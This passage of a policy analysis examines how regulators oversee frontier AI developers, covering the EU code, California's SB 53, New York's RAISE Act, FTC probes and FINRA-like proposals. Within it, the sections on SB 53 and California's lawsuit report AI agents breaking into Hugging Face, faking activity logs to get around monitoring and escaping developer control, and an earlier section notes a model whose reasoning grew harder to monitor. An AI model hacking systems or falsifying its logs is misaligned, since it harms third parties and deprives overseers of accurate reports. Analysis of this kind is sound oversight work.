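The code had 27 signatories by mid-September 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

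Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the providers didn't get everything they wanted from the workshops. The code may still be mild, since a company may refuse even mild rules if it expects stricter ones to follow.

The Commission has said it will trust companies that signed the code more and send more requests for information to those that didn't. This saves work for a small office, but the signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models most need checking. The office has not been lenient with them so far. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice in its first four months.

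The code also leaves many of the standards to the companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that more access won't help if the office then has to judge developers by the developers' own criteria. One of its examples is OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused a task, which could mean it was unable or only unwilling. OpenAI made the cautious choice and counted refusals as if the model had succeeded at the task, but another developer could count them as failures and report a much safer-looking model. OpenAI also disclosed in the report that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway.

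She proposes that the office publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, and have every developer state what it chose and why. This would cost little and make the companies' reports easier to compare, but it would not show whether the reported results are true. In a November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

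### Do strong powers make up for a small staff?

Legal powers save the AI Office labor because it can set a deadline and make the developer assemble the evidence, whereas AISI has to negotiate for each model. Developers also have reason to write carefully, since a misleading answer can lead to a fine and they can't know which claim the office will test. With help from contractors, forty capable people could probably check one or two important claims a year at each of the largest developers. If the office chose those claims at random, it might deter developers from exaggerating in the claims it doesn't check.

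But the office has to know what to ask for, as the FAA's experience with MCAS showed. A developer can also answer a broad request with thousands of pages, the kind of flooding Wagner describes. The office's most valuable new power, white-box access with the logging switched off, also takes the most skill to use, and the office had not used it by early December.

Politics may also hold the office back. The office is part of the Commission, whose members have to weigh a fine on an American company against relations with Washington, and McNeil reports that earlier EU fines had already annoyed President Trump. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that found the commissioners undecided about stricter regulation, partly because of the economic cost if other countries did not follow. More engineers would not remove that hesitation, though a solid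 test result would make it harder to defend.

The office's powers have so far done much more to solve the access problem that AISI faced than to solve the office's own lack of expertise. Under the AI Act, the office could have demanded access to the models that AISI had to wait for in September, at least once they were on sale in the EU, but it would have had fewer people than AISI to test them. Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier developers would face the same shortage, since placing two people at each of five companies would take a quarter of the safety unit's staff.

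## Penalties for false safety claims: California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

A government can also treat a safety claim like an advertisement and punish the company if the claim is false. The agency doesn't always have to test the product, because it can demand the company's records and question its staff under oath. California did this for frontier developers in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is using a much older law to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

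### What SB 53 requires

Most of SB 53's duties, in force since January 2026, fall on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do about it, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage risks from models used only inside the company
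- follow the framework, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose
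- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them

The law lets a company decide most of what goes into its framework but requires it to keep the promises it makes there, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. The ban therefore would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers,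 though ordinary consumer law might.

A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer says that its safeguard against requests for bioweapons fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. A regulator would need about 30,000 trials to test this itself, but might need none if it had the developer's own results. If those results show 20 failures in 10,000 trials, the company had evidence against the claim when it made it. If they show no failures in 30,000 trials, and the company learned only later that its automated grader had missed some failures, the claim was false but probably legal.

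Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for fines under SB 53. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the cut among the late changes, along with the good-faith exemption. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover is far more threatening, although a developer publicly found to have lied could lose more money from customers leaving than from either fine.

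Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, without anyone's approval. But they must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

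### Whom a whistleblower may tell

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. If the developer retaliates, they can sue it themselves, ask the court to stop the retaliation and, if they win, recover their legal fees. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

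The protection has large gaps. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may not qualify, and a late change to the bill removed contractors. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so the protection probably wouldn't cover conversations with the evaluator METR. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and one of them said such conversations led to the dispute.

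### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

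To decide the case, the attorney general would have to settle both what the framework promised and whether the model had this kind of autonomy. Lawyers can interpret the framework, but assessing the model's autonomy requires people who can judge AI tests. OpenAI said that it had no definitive measure of this autonomy and relied on proxies and the opinion of its own experts. Good faith might not help the company, because the exemption covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

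### Why the Hugging Face hack did not trigger the law

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

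SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which comes close to this definition. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But experts could still disagree on the technical question of whether the faked logs showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

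In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, a year after lobbying against the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be true, but leaving those models out is still a gap in the law.

### California sues under older laws

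California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

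This is very close to what SB 53 prohibits, but the title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. Those laws have no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They also let a judge order changes to a business, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 may still matter in the case because California's unfair competition law covers breaches of other statutes.

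OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The court has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, and no fine under SB 53 itself has become public.

### New York's fee-funded office

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The two laws differ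 more in how the states will enforce them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Incident reports | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To a new financial services office within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as Hochul announced |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general |
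| Fee on developers | None | Large developers share the office's costs |
| New reporting duties | Need a new law | The office can add them by regulation |

The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the state every two years and pay "pro rata assessments", a share of the office's running costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law had such a fee. As with the FDA's user fees, a developer can't pick its examiner or stop paying because it dislikes a finding.

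New York can use the fee to pay technical staff, but it still has to find them. If the office hired 20 engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each and five developers shared the cost equally, each developer would pay $4 million a year. State pay rules would probably rule out such salaries, so the office may have to recruit people who will accept much less. The department already enforces a cybersecurity regulation on financial companies, so it has experience comparing written procedures with what companies do, but until now it has had little reason to employ people who can judge a test of a model's dangerous abilities.

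An early version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to hire outside auditors, but a later amendment removed this requirement. The office's power to write regulations may partly make up for that. According to MultiState, the law lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". New York could therefore close a gap like the one the Hugging Face hack exposed without new legislation, at least if a court agreed that the law allows this.

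### Has Washington blocked the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Neither had done so by November 2026, when SB 53 was in force and the RAISE Act was due to start in January 2027. Illinois had passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

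California's emergency office can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as SB 53 on incident reporting, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. New York's office has a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### The federal investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, according to Axios's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites Axios's source as saying that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of the companies' privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC would send demands to other AI organizations. If those organizations include outside evaluators,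 the agency could see which findings a developer asked them to change.

The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The legal basis is the FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so a developer that honestly believed a false claim could still lose. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Both rules are broader than SB 53 because they don't require a catastrophic risk. But a technical report written for specialists may be harder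 to treat as a claim to consumers than an advertisement that calls a product safe.

The FTC's first penalty is also weak, because it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under this general power. It gets an order that forbids the practice, and can then seek over $50,000 for each violation of that order. The order may matter more to a developer than the money, since the FTC often requires companies to undergo regular outside assessments for up to 20 years. Such an order could give the public the audits that both state laws left out.

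OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC is better protected from the companies than from the president, who appoints its commissioners and dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. California's attorney general is an elected Democrat. Either might choose a target partly for political reasons, but both have to persuade a judge before they can penalize a developer, which the Commerce Department did not have to do before it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

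### What records and witnesses can show

Testing a model cannot establish what a company's managers knew when they made a claim. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face hack, study only 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded. They could describe what the agents did, but not whether the company had ignored warnings.

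A subpoena doesn't require that kind of agreement. An investigator can ask for the alerts from May, the messages about them, and the names of everyone who decided to continue. A subpoena can also uncover test results that a developer left out of its published report, or an engineer's objection that never became public. Congress also got its best evidence about Boeing's MCAS from internal records, but only after two crashes.

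Investigators can use sworn testimony to learn what people didn't write down. An executive who lies under oath commits a crime, and investigators can compare the executive's answers with documents and other witnesses' accounts. Whistleblowers can save investigators months of work because they know which meeting or file to ask about. Without them, an agency may send a broad demand for documents and receive too little or far too much.

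California seems to have received too little information from its subpoenas. Its complaint says that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But the investigation also produced a number that no test could have supplied, because OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An agency can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and a frontier developer may release several new models before the dispute is settled.

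Records can show that a developer believed its safeguard was weak, or that it hid bad results. But even a complete set of records can't establish that a safeguard works if the developer never tested it properly, or reveal a model's hidden objective that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Who interprets the evidence?

Lawyers can understand an email in which an engineer calls a claim false, but they need help to judge what an evaluation log proves. In 2025, Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023 to help its lawyers with technical subjects. Neither agency is set up to run the kind of large tests of frontier models that AISI runs.

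An enforcement agency has to understand a few important claims well, not assess every new model, and it can hire expert witnesses for a particular case. But it still needs someone on staff who can write a precise demand for information and notice what is missing from the answer. California's Office of Emergency Services has a harder job because it reviews incident reports from every frontier developer and has to recognize the serious ones.

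Experts are scarce, so these agencies compete for them with the companies they investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises governments on how to carry out laws like SB 53. One of its 18 writers and advisers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and two others have gone to frontier developers, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

### Does liability make companies say less?

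A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its introduction on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". This suggests that the commenter's worry is reasonable, since a lawyer who read the complaint might well advise other executives not to give such estimates.

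SB 53 limits the problem by making some disclosures compulsory. A large developer can still cancel an interview, but it can't release a new frontier model in California without summarizing its risk assessments. The good-faith exemption also protects honest estimates that turn out to be wrong. The law does less to prevent vague claims. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework contained a fairly specific promise. Other developers may conclude that "we apply appropriate safeguards" is safer to publish than a list of safeguards for each level of risk, and SB 53 lets them rewrite their frameworks as long as they explain why.

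Liability that covers omissions can also make companies disclose more. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors shortly before it sold shares to the public that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. American securities law punishes a company that leaves out a risk investors would want to know about, so Anthropic could have been penalized for omitting this one. A regulator could apply the same principle to safety frameworks by specifying which results, thresholds and failed tests every developer must report. New York's office may be able to do this through its power to add reporting requirements, while California would probably have to amend its law.

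## An industry-funded regulator modeled on Wall Street's FINRA

New York will charge frontier developers for the office that oversees them but gives them no part in running that office. Google and others have proposed a body that developers would pay for and help govern, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

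### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO). It has roughly 3,000 member firms, and a brokerage generally has to join before it can sell securities to the public. FINRA makes and enforces its rules like this:

1. Its staff draft a rule, often with advice from committees of people in the industry, and its board approves the draft.
2. The SEC normally asks for public comments, then approves or rejects the rule. It can also add to FINRA's existing rules or delete them.
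3. The approved rule binds every member with the force of law, and FINRA's examiners inspect members' records to see whether they follow it.
4. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rule. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas, who has written the most detailed plan for an AI version. Congress has used similar bodies to oversee futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

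FINRA charges its members compulsory fees, so it doesn't need money from Congress, and as a private body it isn't bound by the civil service pay scale. That would be attractive for AI, where public agencies can't match developers' salaries. But the fees also mean that brokers pay the people who inspect them.

### The companies' plans

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework in June, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for a similar body in a personal essay. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent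 body that would vet models with input from the industry.

| Plan | Who would test the models? | Could the tester stop a release? | Who would be in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body, working with government laboratories on national security | Not at first; later, a model would have to pass before US release | A mostly independent board under federal oversight |
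| OpenAI | The government's testing center, plus private assessors certified by the center | No | The Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member |
| Anthropic | A federal testing regime like the FAA's | Yes, and the government could also reverse a release | The government |
| Thomas | The SRO's own staff | Yes | A mostly independent board under a government supervisor |

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he would make testing a condition of selling in the United States once it had proved "effective and robust". He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Someone has to decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, and developers that dislike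 them will have a reason to argue for delay. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio's demand for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make testing compulsory for the most capable models as soon as the government's center was ready to do it. The center could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If the center missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

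This is the opposite of the FDA's rule, which keeps a drug off the market until the agency decides. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique that borrows OpenAI's title, points out that the strength of the requirement would depend on the center's capacity. If the deadline were 30 days and the center could manage only one evaluation at a time, two of three models arriving together could go on sale untested. OpenAI and Anthropic released three new models between them on September 22. OpenAI wants Congress to give the center more money and let it hire faster at competitive pay, which would reduce the problem.

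The duty to publish is the best part of OpenAI's plan, because a company that ignored an alarming result would have to do so in public. But the developer would do the publishing, and Khan notes that developers would also decide what to redact from the plan's regular safety reports. She suggests that they file an unredacted version with a regulator. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress did that before the center could carry out the tests, there would not yet be a working replacement for the state laws.

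Anthropic proposed a much stronger regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. Anthropic published this plan on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department made it withdraw Fable 5. The proposal is hard to explain as simple self-interest, since Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration that would have held the power. All three companies could still gain from a complicated certification process, because they have the lawyers and technical staff to get through it and a startup may not.

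### Who would join?

FINRA's members range from large banks to small local brokerages. An AI version would probably begin with about six companies. Thomas's plan depends on checks borrowed from much larger organizations, and some of those checks would work differently in such a small group.

Thomas would require any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to become a member. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, but its main duties apply only to companies that also meet a revenue test. Thomas wants startups building large new models to have a vote even before they earn much. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or hold seats on the board.

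The threshold would also determine which companies could vote. One more small brokerage makes no difference to a FINRA election, but a seventh AI company could break a tie between two groups of three. Because existing members would have a strong interest in where the threshold was set, Thomas gives the government supervisor control of it. The supervisor could also designate a company that had structured its business to avoid the rules, and would eventually replace the computing threshold with a test of what models can do.

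### A board with an independent majority

Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors rather than each getting a seat. Elections make sense at FINRA because 3,000 firms can't all sit on a board. But if six companies elected five governors, the result would be close to a seat each, though one company might be left out.

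With ordinary voting, any four companies that agreed on a list could fill all five seats. The law could prevent this by letting each company cast all five of its votes for one candidate. Any two companies could then guarantee themselves a seat by backing the same candidate. Thomas accepts that each founding company may need its own seat at first, with elections starting once membership passes a set number. If that number were ten and the industry stayed at six companies, elections would never begin.

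The companies may not vote as a bloc, since they are fierce rivals and proposed quite different regulators in June. But Thomas worries about groups of companies with shared owners, and Google and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, the industry governors would need only two independents to win a vote if they voted together. FINRA's industry governors would also need only two independents on its larger board, but they come from much more varied firms.

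A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the independents already on the board. Thomas wants this rule so that the industry respects the people who judge it. The supervisor could veto the choice.

Because there are so few companies, the rule gives each of them a lot of power over who oversees it. Three of the five industry governors could reject every candidate they considered too strict. They could also leave seats empty, and if three of the seven independents retired and weren't replaced, industry would have a five-to-four majority. The law could let the supervisor fill any seat that stayed empty for 60 days, but the supervisor answers to the president, so this would bring politics into the part of the plan that Thomas most wants to keep free of it.

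Independent governors may also be hard to find. FINRA counts people as independent only if they have no material business relationship with a member. An AI regulator's members would include some of the world's largest companies, which fund universities and think tanks. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for civil society to take part in setting AI standards, and discloses that Google and Meta donate to Brookings. Hassabis would like winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, on the board, but several of the best-known winners in AI have worked for Google or Meta. Thomas thinks governors need judgment and skill at adversarial oversight more than scientific fame. Choosing governors for those qualities would at least widen the search.

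### A supervisor that can write the rules itself

Once an SRO has written enough rules to satisfy the law, its members may prefer it to stop. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO responds late or inadequately. This combines powers that two agencies already have. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard but can't punish a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules directly.

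The supervisor's threat to write a rule itself if the SRO refuses works only if the companies believe it. The SEC has thousands of employees and decades of experience with brokers, but Thomas rejects it as supervisor because it lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the evaluation staff of the government's testing center, which was called CAISI when he wrote. The center still had little money and no permanent director in November, so a developer could reasonably doubt that it would write a good rule on a subject such as hidden objectives.

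Thomas would also have the supervisor approve the SRO's budget, hear appeals, punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules, and keep a register of open-weight models that the supervisor had tested at public expense. An SRO might let the government employ fewer people than direct regulation would, but the supervisor would still need enough experts to notice when the SRO was wrong. The FAA could take work back from Boeing after 2019 because it still employed its own inspectors.

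The supervisor would also carry political risk, because a president could use it to reject governors, hold up the budget or rewrite rules. Thomas would limit those rewrites to the SRO's listed subjects, require the supervisor to take public comment and give reasons, and let companies challenge the changes in court. He argues that a private board is still better protected than a public one, since presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Only the board could dismiss its members, whose terms would last more than four years. This is a serious advantage over the testing center, whose director the administration can replace within days.

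### Could it punish one of six?

The SRO would examine companies throughout a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass its tests. That would close a gap in the EU's rules, which may not apply to a model until its developer puts it on the market. The staff who enforce the rules would be separate from those who design the tests. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixes the problem.

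Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because they want someone to scrutinize their rivals. That seems plausible for OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders are openly hostile to each other. But each company also knows that the regulator will scrutinize it too. Six companies can learn to go easy on one another without discussing it, which would be much harder for 3,000.

FINRA can also expel a small brokerage without much disruption because its customers can move elsewhere, but suspending a frontier model affects far more people. The government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and relented within three weeks. An SRO that depended on a few large members would probably find it even harder to keep a suspension in place. Thomas leaves suspensions and large fines to the supervisor, so the body with the fewest experts would make the hardest decisions.

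He would also have each developer appoint safety officers, who would need a license from the SRO to sign off on important tests. The officers would form a cross-company committee that could report new risks directly to the board. They would depend on their company for their salary, like the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. But they would have more reason than those engineers to resist pressure, because they could lose their license for approving a bad test and could take it with them to another employer.

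### A levy on computing

If six developers split the cost of a self-regulatory organization equally, each would provide 17 percent of its budget, compared with about 0.03 percent for each FINRA member under an equal split. Thomas would avoid relying on a few developers by charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate. A 0.2 percent levy on $100 billion of computing would raise $200 million a year, enough to pay 200 engineers at his figure of $1 million each.

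The minimum rate probably protects the SRO better than charging computing providers instead of developers. The largest providers include Google, which trains its own frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon, which are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not much more independent of the industry than the developers are. But if the law requires them to pay and sets the range of rates, they can't threaten to cut off the SRO's funding after a bad report. The law would also have to cover computing that a company provides to itself, or developers with their own data centers could escape most of the levy.

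### What happened when industries paid their overseers

In 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board studied why examiners had missed two very large frauds at firms they had examined, Bernard Madoff's scheme and Allen Stanford's sale of about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Its staff hesitated partly because they doubted that certificates from an offshore bank counted as securities.

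Madoff had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. He ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no power to inspect, but the committee found that examiners who inspected his brokerage had seen facts they should have pursued. The committee recommended better training in detecting fraud and wider jurisdiction for FINRA.

The review doesn't show that industry money caused these failures. The SEC, a government agency, also missed Madoff's fraud, despite receiving six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008. The more useful lesson for AI is about jurisdiction, because a regulator that can examine only models on sale could approve every one of them while the danger develops in a model that the company uses internally.

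Other criticism of FINRA is more directly about leniency. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerages that fund it, and that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokerages, so it has an incentive to look for weak enforcement.

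Credit ratings provide stronger evidence that an evaluator's source of funding matters. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the bonds, and could go to another agency if they expected a bad rating. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. The housing crash was so severe that many honest forecasts were wrong too, but an earlier change in how agencies charged allows a cleaner comparison.

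In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds and found that Moody's were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, calls credit ratings the closest parallel to companies paying for their own evaluators. The parallel fits OpenAI's plan better than Thomas's. Under OpenAI's blueprint, each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year, and could presumably choose a more lenient one the next year. Under Thomas's plan, a developer could not take its model to a competing SRO. It would have to pay the same body whatever the result, though it would help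 elect that body's board.

### Neutral money for the standards

Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, would divide the work by source of money. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They propose three separate functions:

- **Standards:** only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
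- **Shared tools:** developers would fund common testing software through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators could compare their results.
- **Evaluations:** institutions that serve the public interest would run the tests. RAND could supply expertise in classified research, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could supply expertise in civil rights.

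The developers would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to model access, including access to unreleased systems, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would address the problem AISI had in September, when two developers withheld new models from it.

The division is sensible because whoever writes a standard can make every later test ineffective. But testing software isn't neutral either. If the industry's tools make refusals easy to measure and deception hard, evaluators will produce many more results about refusals. Nguyen and colleagues also don't say where the neutral money would come from. Congress has given the existing center little money, and many foundations interested in AI got theirs from technology companies.

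Thomas argues that Congress could in theory give a public agency everything a self-regulatory organization (SRO) has by letting it pay market salaries, funding it through industry fees, and exempting it from slow rulemaking procedures. But he says Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination, while it has repeatedly created SROs that have it. In his view, the practical choice is between an SRO and an agency that can't hire the people it needs.

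American law already has a model between FINRA and a government agency. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It was a private nonprofit that could pay more than the civil service, and most of its money came from a compulsory fee on public companies. The SEC, rather than the industry, chose its five board members, and only two could be accountants. Higher pay therefore requires a private body with a secure income, but not industry seats on the board.

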